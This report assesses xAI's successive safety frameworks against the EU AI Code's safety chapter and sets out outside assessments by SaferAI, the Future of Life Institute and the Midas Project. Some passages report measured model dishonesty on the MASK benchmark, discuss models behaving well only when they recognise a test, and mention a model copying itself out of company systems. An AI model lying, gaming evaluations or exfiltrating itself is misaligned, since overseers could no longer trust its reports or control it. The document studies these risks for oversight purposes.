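# xAI's Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Code's safety requirements

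## What xAI signed and what it must produce

xAI is the American company, founded by Elon Musk in 2023, that makes the Grok family of AI models. In July 2025 it announced that it would sign part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary text that gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The part it signed, the Safety and Security chapter, requires a company to write down how it assesses the large-scale dangers of its models, how it limits them, and how much danger it is willing to accept. The resulting document goes by the name of Safety and Security Framework. xAI has published something of this kind in several versions, and whether it meets the chapter depends first of all on which version one picks up.

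The Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 is no longer in force. xAI replaced it at the end of December 2025 with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and replaced that with a new version that took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI does not appear to have published a later one, so an assessment of its current framework should use the June 2026 version. The August 2025 framework is still relevant to what xAI had in place in the first months after signing, but conclusions about it don't apply to the later frameworks.

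In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft that covered only future models "not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. The update came in August, about three months late. In the December version, xAI (2025) declared that it complied with a new Californian transparency law, and in the June version, xAI (2026) took much of its vocabulary from the EU chapter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI between those two versions, in February 2026, on undisclosed terms (Fortune, 2026). According to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), the business took the name SpaceXAI in July and would no longer be a separate company. In October, Musk announced that the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI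 after Trump’s AI order*). The company now uses that name in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), although the legal entity there is still SpaceXAI LLC. Its name is still xAI in the June framework and on the Commission's list of signatories.

### What the AI Act requires, and what signing adds

The AI Act places two layers of duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 53 applies to nearly all of them and covers documentation, copyright and a public summary of training data. Article 55 adds duties only for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce their systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect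 the models and the hardware they run on from attack.

A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A company has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model passes this threshold, or after it learns that the model will, and may argue that the model is an exception. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that Grok 4's training used many times the threshold amount. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, companies have until August 2027 to comply, which may help xAI with Grok 4, released in July 2025. It's hard to see how this extension could help with Grok 4.5 and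 its update Grok 4.6, for which xAI gives a training-data cut-off of June 2026.

Article 55 binds xAI whether or not it signs the Code, and signing only changes how xAI can show that it complies. In its guidance to would-be signatories, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether a signatory follows the Code. A company that does not sign must report its own measures and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission also promises that it will not necessarily treat a signatory as having broken its commitments if it has not implemented everything immediately after signing. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

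*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states in the chapter's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. So a company could follow the chapter and still fall short of the law. It could also, in principle, miss a requirement of the chapter and satisfy the law by other adequate means, though as a signatory it would have to explain the omission.

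### One chapter out of three

xAI announced its decision in a post on X on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began to apply. It supported AI safety, it wrote, and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. But it considered other parts of the AI Act and the Code deeply harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions a clear case of overreach. The two chapters it left unsigned deal with transparency (mostly a standard form for documenting a model) and copyright (a policy for complying with EU copyright law). They are much shorter than the one it accepted.

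In September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Below the list, the Commission notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter and will have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". xAI's signature therefore remained in place after the company's sale to SpaceX.

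Those alternative means are mostly not public. xAI has published a summary of the training content of Grok 4.5 and 4.6, but the Act requires such a summary from every provider, whether or not it signed the Code, so the summary doesn't establish how xAI meets the duties covered by the two chapters it didn't sign. The partial signature makes no difference to the safety framework, because a company that signs only the safety chapter takes on all of that chapter.

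### The ten commitments

The chapter consists of ten commitments, which Samwald and colleagues break down into numbered measures. A signatory undertakes to do the following.

1. Adopt a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework, put it into practice, keep it current, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models.
2. Identify each model's systemic risks and write scenarios of how they might come about. Four are compulsory for everyone: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The company must also look for others, and the examples it has to draw on include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.
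3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, modelling the path to harm, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release. Monitoring normally includes free access for independent outside evaluators, even to the version with the fewest safeguards.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria set out in the framework, and proceed only if they are. This covers development and use as well as release.
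5. Build in safeguards robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).
6. Protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. The outside attackers a company must plan for include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model less capable than one that anybody can download is exempt.
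7. Give the AI Office a Model Report, which documents a particular model's risks and safeguards and justifies the decision to go ahead. For its most capable models the company must update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level from the board down, with the staff, money and computing power to match, and promote a culture in which employees can challenge decisions.
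9. Report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.
10. Keep documentation on each model for at least ten years after its release, and publish summaries of the framework and the Model Reports where necessary.

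The framework falls under the first commitment, but it must also describe in general terms how the company carries out, or plans to carry out, all the others. The relaxed requirements for small and medium-sized companies, such as a less detailed Model Report, do not apply to xAI because it is a subsidiary of SpaceX.

### What the framework must contain

Measure 1.1 lists what the framework must contain. The most demanding item is the risk acceptance criteria, which are conditions set in advance for deciding whether a model's risk is low enough to proceed. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must take the form of tiers. Under Measure 4.1, each tier must describe a level of capability that the company can measure, and at least one must be beyond what the model can currently do.

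A company might, for example, set its first biological tier at a model that can answer textbook questions about pathogens, its second at one that can correct a trained biologist's laboratory errors, and its third at one that can guide a novice through the whole process. If its best model is at the second tier, the third is the one it hasn't yet reached. Without that third tier, the company would have no set point for recognising that its next model was different in kind. A company may add other measures to a tier, such as a model's tendency to deceive, but they can't replace the capability. A required refusal rate for dangerous questions, for instance, measures the safeguards but not what the model could do if somebody got past them. A company may use criteria of another kind only for risks outside the compulsory four, and then only if tiers don't suit the risk.

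The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to make decisions, and justify why this keeps each risk, and all of them together, acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its assessment is wrong, since the model may improve after testing, the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, or users may find a way around the safeguards.

The company must also describe in its framework, at a high level, which safeguards it would need at each tier. It must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed, and through what process.

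The framework must also set trigger points at which the company will run quick, often automated evaluations between its full assessments. The company can base these on, for example, dates, the amount of computation used in training, the stage of development, or the number of users given access, but the framework must justify the choice. Whatever the trigger points, the company must do a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and again whenever something materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. Finally, the framework must state who is responsible for what, and how the company will update the framework and approve the new version.

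The whole document must be "state-of-the-art", which the chapter's glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers of such models already accept as best practice. Taken literally, this is a severe standard. It also changes over time, so a framework that was good enough in August 2025 could later fall short even if its text stayed the same.

### Deadlines and updates

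The company must have confirmed the framework, meaning that it has passed the company's own approval procedure, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or two weeks before that model goes on the market, whichever comes first. A company that notifies on 15 January, while its model is still in training, needs a confirmed framework by 12 February, even if it plans no release until the summer. Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office must then receive access to the unredacted text, and to every update, within five business days.

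Measure 1.3 requires the company to review its framework every twelve months, counted from the model's release, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework, or its adherence to it, has materially weakened. A serious incident can be such a reason, even if it involves another company's similar model. In the review, the company assesses whether its procedures suit the risks of its models, now and over the coming year, and records any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

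The Model Report has a separate deadline. The company must give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, provided it submits an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

### The public text and the regulator's text

The chapter gives outsiders no right to see the full framework. Under Measure 10.2, a company must publish only a summarised version, and only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can cut material to protect its safeguards and commercial secrets. The AI Office receives the full framework and is bound by the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act. In its December 2025 framework, xAI wrote that it might redact what it published and might give unredacted versions to "appropriate government agencies".

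This limits what anyone can conclude from the published June 2026 framework. If a required item is missing, xAI may have omitted it or may have put it in a fuller text that only the AI Office holds. The second explanation is more plausible for some items than for others. A forecast of when Grok will reach a dangerous level of capability is commercially sensitive, and a company could reasonably withhold it. It is much harder to see why xAI would withhold the fact that risk tiers exist, or which executive is responsible for them.

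## Checking the framework's text against the requirements

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) came out less than three weeks after the company announced that it would sign the chapter, but it contains no reference to the Code. By contrast, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the version now in force, cites the chapter in its footnotes and takes up its topics in roughly the same order. As one would expect, the June 2026 version comes closer to the requirements on most points. On a few it is further away, because xAI removed specifics that it had published in August and put nothing in their place.

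The version in between, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept most of the August wording. It added the company's declaration about California's law but still did not refer to the EU Code. The main addition relevant to the chapter was periodic audits by "risk owners", the people xAI makes responsible for particular risks.

In the table, "met" means the published text contains what the chapter requires. "Not shown in public" means the published text doesn't, though a fuller text held by the AI Office might.

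| Requirement | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the four compulsory risks | Partly met: nothing on manipulation | Met, though manipulation gets only a definition |
| Measurable risk tiers | Not shown in public: two pass marks instead | Not shown in public: mentions tiers, publishes none |
| Safeguards needed at each tier | Not shown in public | Not shown in public |
| Safety margin | Not shown in public | Partly met: promised, but not described |
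| Proceed only if risks are acceptable | Partly met: benefits may outweigh a benchmark's warning | Met for the basic rule; follow-up steps are optional |
| Security goal | Partly met: one vaguely described attacker | Met |
| Independent outside evaluation | Partly met: unnamed testers, cyber only | Not shown in public |
| Allocation of responsibility | Partly met: unnamed risk owners | Partly met: unnamed risk owners, compliance reviews |
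| Serious incident reporting | Partly met: may notify law enforcement | Partly met: will report when the law requires it |
| Trigger points for lighter evaluations | Not shown in public | Partly met: four examples, no justification |
| Forecast of reaching the next tier | Not shown in public | Not shown in public |
| Outside influence on decisions to proceed | Not shown in public | Not shown in public |
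| Update process and changelog | Partly met: a date and a promise of updates | Partly met: a date and periodic reviews |

### The risks covered

xAI's August framework sorted risks into malicious use and loss of control. Its most developed part concerns biological and chemical weapons. xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and several other expert bodies to identify the steps a weapon-maker must complete, such as evading supply controls, acquiring a pathogen and carrying out the laboratory work. It then built filters to block detailed help with those steps. It judged the radiological and nuclear risk acceptable, on the grounds that Grok had no secret nuclear data and that governments guard the materials closely. For cyber-attacks, it relied on Grok's basic training to refuse criminal requests, because outside testers had found the models less able than a human professional.

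The framework has no section on manipulation. xAI did test for deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery of the user), but it treated them as signs that a model might escape control. The manipulation risk in the chapter is instead that a model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The June 2026 framework names all four risks and cites the chapter as the source of the list, but it sets out an approach to only three. It defines the fourth, manipulation, in one sentence and gives no tests or safeguards specific to it. This identifies the risk but gives almost no information about how xAI limits it.

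None of the three versions discusses child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, two of the chapter's examples of further risks to look for. The omission matters less because, under the chapter, the results of that search belong in the Model Report. The framework only has to describe the process, which the June version does in outline.

### Two pass marks and no tiers

xAI set two risk acceptance criteria in August, both of them numbers. For biology and chemistry, it wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions with SecureBio, and would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. If the set held 200 restricted questions (xAI did not publish its size), nine answers would pass and ten would fail. For loss of control, the model's dishonesty rate on MASK had to be below 1 in 2. MASK is a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral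 question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model with a dishonesty rate of 49% would pass.

These are measurable criteria fixed in advance, which is more than xAI published in June, but they aren't the tiers that the chapter requires. The restricted-question score in effect measures how often a model refuses, not how capable it is. Suppose two models each answer 4% of the restricted questions, and one barely understands virology while the other could guide a novice through the laboratory work. Both pass with the same score, although a restricted answer from the more capable model is far more dangerous.

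The MASK score measures a tendency to lie, which isn't a capability either. xAI noted that larger models may become more accurate without becoming more honest. The score could therefore stay flat while a model became much better at acting on its own. Neither number marks a capability level that Grok has yet to reach, and xAI set no number for cyber-attacks.

xAI already had much of the material for real tiers. The August framework lists four tests of dangerous capability:

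- the Virology Capabilities Test, on practical laboratory skills;
- WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity;
- BioLP-bench, in which a model must find the mistake that somebody has planted in a laboratory protocol;
- Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges.

xAI attached no cut-off to any of them. It wrote that it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks, and xAI repeated the plan in December. By June the plan had gone, along with the names of the four tests and both numbers. What xAI offers instead is a statement that it reviews the risk tiers for each category and incorporates appropriate safety margins. It publishes neither the tiers nor the size of the margins.

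In August xAI rated its models below a human professional at cyber-attacks. In June it wrote that frontier models could already give meaningful help with reconnaissance, writing exploits and planning attacks. If those models include Grok, it has probably crossed a threshold that a sensible set of tiers would include. An outsider can't tell whether xAI set such a threshold or what extra safeguards crossing it would trigger.

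A week before xAI's August version, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, released a sample framework based on the chapter that is fuller than xAI's. In the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model reaches the cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and make its best effort both to filter harmful requests and to train the model to refuse them.

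In the sample, a model reaches the biological and chemical tier if it makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. METR makes this measurable by naming three models whose developers had already taken precautions against that danger, and it presumes that any model with similar benchmark scores has reached the tier. A company already at that tier must add a higher one.

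METR cautions that its sample may not fully adhere to the Code, and two parts of it give xAI some support. METR left the manipulation tier blank, which suggests that a measurable one is hard to write. It also excluded nuclear weapons from its tier because materials are so hard to obtain, much as xAI had argued. Still, METR had publicly shown what a capability tier with matching safeguards could look like before xAI published either number.

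### The decision to proceed

Measure 4.2 allows a developer to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. In its August framework, xAI gave itself more discretion. It said it would balance various factors, and that a release's expected benefits could conceivably outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. It gave the example of a model with a high risk of some cyber misuse that is released to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers.

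The example is reasonable. The chapter mentions limiting access to vetted users as a safeguard, so xAI could have argued that such a release kept the risk acceptable. But the clause is much broader than the example. It could apply to any type of release, and xAI set no limit on how much risk a benefit could outweigh. Measure 4.1 contains no such exception. xAI kept the clause in December and removed it in June.

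In its place, xAI adopted the rule in Measure 4.2 almost word for word. The company will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. This is the biggest improvement in the June text, but without published tiers, outsiders cannot check how xAI applies the rule.

The next lines of xAI's framework are weaker. If risks are unacceptable, or may soon become so, the EU AI Code requires a company to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. xAI promises "appropriate measures", but says only that it *may* limit some features to trusted parties, add controls for certain users, or assess the risks again. It doesn't mention withdrawal or recall. The framework's basic rule suggests that xAI would hold back a new model that failed its assessment, but it is less clear what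 would happen to a model already in use.

xAI's use of "may" is harmless where the chapter offers options, such as ways to gather information. It matters where the chapter uses "will", as it does for these follow-up steps and for the lighter evaluations between full assessments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that most use similarly discretionary phrases for significant actions such as pausing development. They point out that outsiders therefore can't predict what a company will do or determine afterwards whether it kept its word.

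### Security, outside testing and incidents

xAI claimed in August that its security standards were sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. That phrase doesn't specify the attacker's resources, so it could describe a lone hobbyist or an organised criminal group. The chapter's benchmark attacker has a team, a budget and major hacking infrastructure already in place. xAI's August text also did not mention insiders, which in the chapter include the model itself, should it try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

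The June version is much better on security. xAI commits to maintaining a documented Security Goal that covers sophisticated non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored attackers, and to reviewing it at least every year. It bases its controls on NIST 800-171, an American standard for protecting sensitive information. The goal itself is not public, but as a general description, this is probably the strongest part of the document.

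xAI disclosed less about outside testing in June than in August. The chapter requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is no riskier than an existing safe model or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. In August xAI cited independent tests of its models' hacking skills, without naming the testers. In June it mentioned "human expert red-teaming", in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses, but didn't specify whether the specialists came from outside the company. It also didn't mention the access that independent evaluators should have after release.

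In August, xAI said it might notify law enforcement of serious incidents if it thought this was warranted. It now commits to reporting incidents to the authorities within the required deadlines whenever applicable law makes them reportable. However, the AI Act only requires companies to report "without undue delay". The fixed deadlines come only from the chapter, so xAI's wording doesn't clearly commit it to them.

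### Who is responsible, and when xAI checks

All three versions assign risks to owners, but none identifies the owners, even by job title. Samwald and colleagues divide responsibility into four jobs: overseeing the company's handling of risk, managing the risks, monitoring how well this works, and giving the board independent assurance about it. One way to satisfy the requirement is to assign monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The audits xAI introduced in December fit this division badly, because the risk owners would have been checking their own work. The June text replaces those audits with "legal and compliance reviews". It mentions no board, committee or executive. It also omits the earlier promise that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously and without retaliation. In METR's sample, the equivalent passage is four short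 paragraphs with blanks for posts such as Head of Research and Chief Risk Officer.

The June framework lists four possible trigger points for lighter evaluations: the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a change in use that materially increases risk, and reason to believe that the risks are no longer acceptable. But xAI doesn't give the justification that the chapter requires for this choice, and none of the four is tied to progress in training, when a new capability might first appear. METR suggests a check each time effective computing power doubles, after each later phase of training, and before new teams gain access.

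xAI also promises a full assessment of its models at least once a year, with evaluations before any public release. That falls short of the chapter's six-month cycle for the most capable models, which METR spells out in the November 2025 revision of its sample. The difference may be small in practice if xAI keeps releasing new models quickly.

No version includes a forecast of when Grok will reach a higher tier. In August xAI said only that it might publish two kinds of information that could inform one: a survey of employees about coming capability gains and a measure of how much of its code its own models write. METR's template has space for the dates by which the company sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing its current tier, and for the reasoning behind them.

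The June document also lacks the required version number and changelog. In the changelog, xAI would have had to explain why it removed the two numerical thresholds.

### How far xAI's defence goes

xAI has a fair case under Measure 1.1, which requires a "high-level description" of the company's processes. The June text provides one for most of them, using the chapter's own terms. Much of the detail a critic might find missing belongs elsewhere. Test results and the instructions that shape Grok's behaviour, for example, go in the Model Report. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the report should include these instructions for every product in which the company uses the model, and notes that Grok 4's chat version and its developer interface had different instructions.

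METR reads the "high-level description" even more narrowly, as covering only the commitments on assessing risks, safeguards and security. On that reading, xAI did not need to describe its incident reporting. The chapter's glossary suggests otherwise, because it lists incident reporting among the "governance mitigations", which a framework must describe.

The defence works for evaluation methods and security details, but not for the tiers, trigger points or forecasts. Samwald and colleagues list these last three separately, as content the framework must have "in addition" to the high-level description, and require a justification for each. So the full text has to include them, even if the public one doesn't.

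The AI Office may hold a longer version with measurable tiers and dated forecasts, which would close the largest gaps in the table. There are some reasons to doubt this. The June document isn't labelled a summary, and it lacks the earlier statement that xAI might redact what it publishes. Two other signatories also publish their tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section that sets out risk tiers for all four compulsory risks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has an appendix of capability thresholds, including ones for manipulation and loss of control, followed by a change log.

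Confidentiality can't explain why some of xAI's published rules are weaker than the chapter's. Two examples are the optional steps after a failed assessment and the yearly interval for full assessments. A stricter confidential text could correct both, but xAI would then be telling the public something different from what it had told the regulator.

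## What outside assessors found and how xAI compares with other companies

The August 2025 framework had at least one rule precise enough for outsiders to check. It required a model's dishonesty rate on MASK to be below 50% before xAI would deploy it. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a rate of 71.9%. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists this among several cases in which an AI company set aside its own rules. The article comes from the Midas Project, which tracks changes to such rules and breaches of them.

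In one MASK test, the model has to act as a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and win over tourists, one of whom asks if the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also put the question to the model without the marketing role. If the two answers differ, the first counts as a lie. In 1,000 such tests, a model could lie 499 times and still pass. At 71.9%, Grok Code Fast 1 would lie 719 times, 220 more than the rule allowed. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which would be 490 lies and a pass with nine to spare. (Gallagher prints this as an honesty rate but evidently means dishonesty, since the article places it just below the threshold.)

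With a dishonesty rate of 49%, the model was honest less than 51% of the time, because some answers were evasive and on some questions it had no settled belief. Grok 2, an older model, lied in 63% of tests and was honest in 14%.

xAI defended the release in the model card, the document of test results that accompanies a model. It wrote that Grok Code Fast 1 was for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks largely by itself, and that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant. The MASK result therefore raised no serious concern. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater in agentic use. This is a good reply, since a coding agent can run commands and change files with nobody reading each step.

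xAI also argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. This is the better defence. A dishonest model that can't do much is less of a threat than a capable one, and the EU chapter's capability tiers follow the same logic. But xAI had written no such exception into its rule. The August framework did allow for a release whose benefits outweighed a benchmark's warning, but xAI argued that the risk was low, not that the benefits were large.

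So xAI broke its own framework, but not necessarily the Code's safety chapter. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and a coding model weaker than Grok 4 may not be one. xAI had dropped the threshold by June 2026, so it doesn't apply to the company's newer models.

Stelling and colleagues point to two earlier problems. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results, and published the card only in August. xAI's February draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them, and the August version dropped the thresholds. Although the timing looks bad, the draft may not have applied to Grok 4, because it covered only models that were not yet in development in February.

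### What MASK can show about loss of control

A model could pass MASK easily and still be dangerous. The zoo's assistant lies because its employer wants to sell tickets, which is closer to obedience than to rebellion. The more serious fear is that a model with its own goals will behave well during testing so that its developer releases it. Such a model would have good reason to score well on MASK, and might easily recognise a question about mammoths as a test.

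A model might also have harmful aims and tell the truth about them, so honesty doesn't guarantee good intentions. If xAI trained Grok specifically to lower its MASK score, the score would become a less reliable measure of Grok's honesty in other situations.

MASK is still relevant, because developers supervise models partly by asking them what they have done, and a model that lies under slight pressure is harder to supervise this way. A high dishonesty rate is therefore worrying, even though a low one provides little reassurance. That would justify using MASK as one warning sign among several, but in August xAI made it the only pass mark for loss of control.

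In June, xAI described a broader approach that includes behavioural tests, simulated deployments in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) and monitoring after release. These methods come closer to testing what a model does when it has the chance to act, but none has a published pass mark.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned a higher score than a phrase like "may consider". They counted only what was in the framework itself, so a company got no credit for good practices it described elsewhere.

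xAI scored 16%, level with NVIDIA in joint eighth place. The table shows its marks beside those of the other companies in the study that signed the Code.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
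| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI (one chapter) | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

xAI was above the median at identifying and analysing risks. Only xAI and Meta had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, which in xAI's case meant the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Its 5% for treating risks, which covers security, safeguards and evidence that they work, was the lowest of all twelve. The four dimensions carry equal weight, so with a median mark here xAI would have scored 20% overall, the same as Google DeepMind.

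xAI was one of eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, whose frameworks did not describe a senior executive in charge of risk or any similar role.

These marks appear to be for the August 2025 framework, which the study calls the final version. The June 2026 version would probably do better on treating risks, because its security section is stronger, and worse on analysing them, because xAI removed its numbers. The marks also reflect whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company can earn credit for a threshold that is far too lenient.

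The study can't establish whether a company complies with the Code. SaferAI notes that some of its criteria resemble the Code's provisions, but leaves matching them to future work. SaferAI also set a deliberately high standard. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 54%.

Some companies already appear to do much of what the Code's safety chapter requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) looks in company documents for precedents for the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, it cites relevant passages from at least five companies. The comparison predates xAI's August framework.

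### The Future of Life Institute's tables

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared the frameworks more directly with the Code. In November 2025 it published tables that set companies' texts beside the relevant measures, without scoring them. The entries below are for xAI's August 2025 framework and its rivals' frameworks at the time.

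| | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | Not defined | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on advice from a safety group | Company councils review response plans |
| Who oversees the process | Nobody identified | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board committee that can reverse decisions | AGI Safety Council |
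| Audit | Not mentioned | Audits of the security programme | Independent security audits | Mentioned only as an example |
| Search for unknown risks | No specific process | No specific process before release | Adversarial testing and rewards for finding flaws | Promise to keep looking for other severe risks |

The clearest difference is in decision-making. Anthropic and OpenAI specified in their frameworks who had the final say over a release and who could challenge it. The Google DeepMind entries are weaker than they look, because the institute took its information about the councils from an earlier version of the framework. xAI was no worse than Anthropic on unknown risks.

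The Future of Life Institute also observed that xAI's safeguards were not connected to its thresholds. xAI listed safety training, instructions to the model and filters, but did not say which of them a bad test result would trigger. This probably also helps explain SaferAI's 5% score.

### The failing grade in July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also grade AI companies on safety twice a year. In December 2025, xAI ranked fourth of eight with a grade in the D range, according to Fortune (2025). The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, ranked xAI seventh of nine with an F and Anthropic first with only a C+.

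Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. xAI received a D for its safety framework, a D for sharing information and a D- for assessing risks. It received an F in the other three: current harms, governance, and preparation for AI that might threaten humanity's survival. The framework was one of xAI's better areas, and its failing overall grade came mostly from the others. But xAI's framework grade was the lowest among companies that had published a framework, since the four companies with lower marks had not published one.

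The reviewers gave xAI some credit for its threat modelling. Their main criticism was that the framework named no decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The release of Grok Code Fast 1 is an example of this problem. They also criticised xAI's risk assessment for weak testing and a lack of data on whether Grok could do AI research. On current harms, they cited reports that people had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material on a large scale and to undress people, including minors, in images.

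Part of the fall may have come from a change in method. The institute added two indicators to the current harms area, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that xAI did not answer the institute's survey. The company may therefore also have lost marks for practices it hadn't made public.

The index doesn't cover the June 2026 framework, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. It used the August 2025 framework, even though xAI had replaced it five months before that date. The mistake probably made little difference, since xAI had kept most of the wording. The June framework might have earned a better grade for its rule on accepting risk and its security section, but it still names no decision-maker.

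OpenAI may have had a similar problem. The reviewers judged it by its April 2025 framework, although it had published another, based on the EU Code, in the last week of May 2026, according to *AI Regulation Fractures on Three Fronts* (2026).

The grades also depend on the reviewers' own judgment, because the indicators had no fixed weights. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers were judging good practice, so a low grade doesn't establish that a company has broken the AI Act or the Code.

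Signing the Code was a poor predictor of these grades. Mistral signed, but it has no public framework and came last. It may have given the AI Office a framework that it hasn't published, so its grade doesn't show that it failed to write one. DeepSeek hasn't signed and also has no public framework. Meta hasn't signed either, but it received a C- for its framework and scored 21% in SaferAI's study, ahead of xAI both times.

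### Capability tiers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The chapter requires capability tiers, so a comparison of companies' tiers is more directly relevant to it. The Future of Life Institute describes the tiers that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by spring 2026.

Anthropic's March 2026 Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. For cyber-attacks, a model reaches the first tier when it can give meaningful assistance and the second when it can run complete operations on its own. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the first tier covers help with known weapons and the second covers help with new ones.

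In June, xAI said that frontier models can help with cyber-attacks. The help it described is close to Anthropic's first tier. xAI could have made this its own first tier and added a second for fully autonomous attacks.

xAI's sentence about tiers also closely resembles one in Anthropic's framework. Both companies write that they review the "risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and refer to "appropriate safety margins". The resemblance may come from the chapter, which uses similar terms. But Anthropic publishes the tiers it refers to, and xAI doesn't.

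Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, gives a better idea of what a safety margin could look like. The company sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical capability level, to warn it that a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. It also recommends a security level for each critical capability, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends at least level 2 for a model that can greatly help with cyber-attacks, and level 4 for one that can automate AI research. xAI's public text has a single Security Goal, with no indication of how it would change as Grok became more capable.

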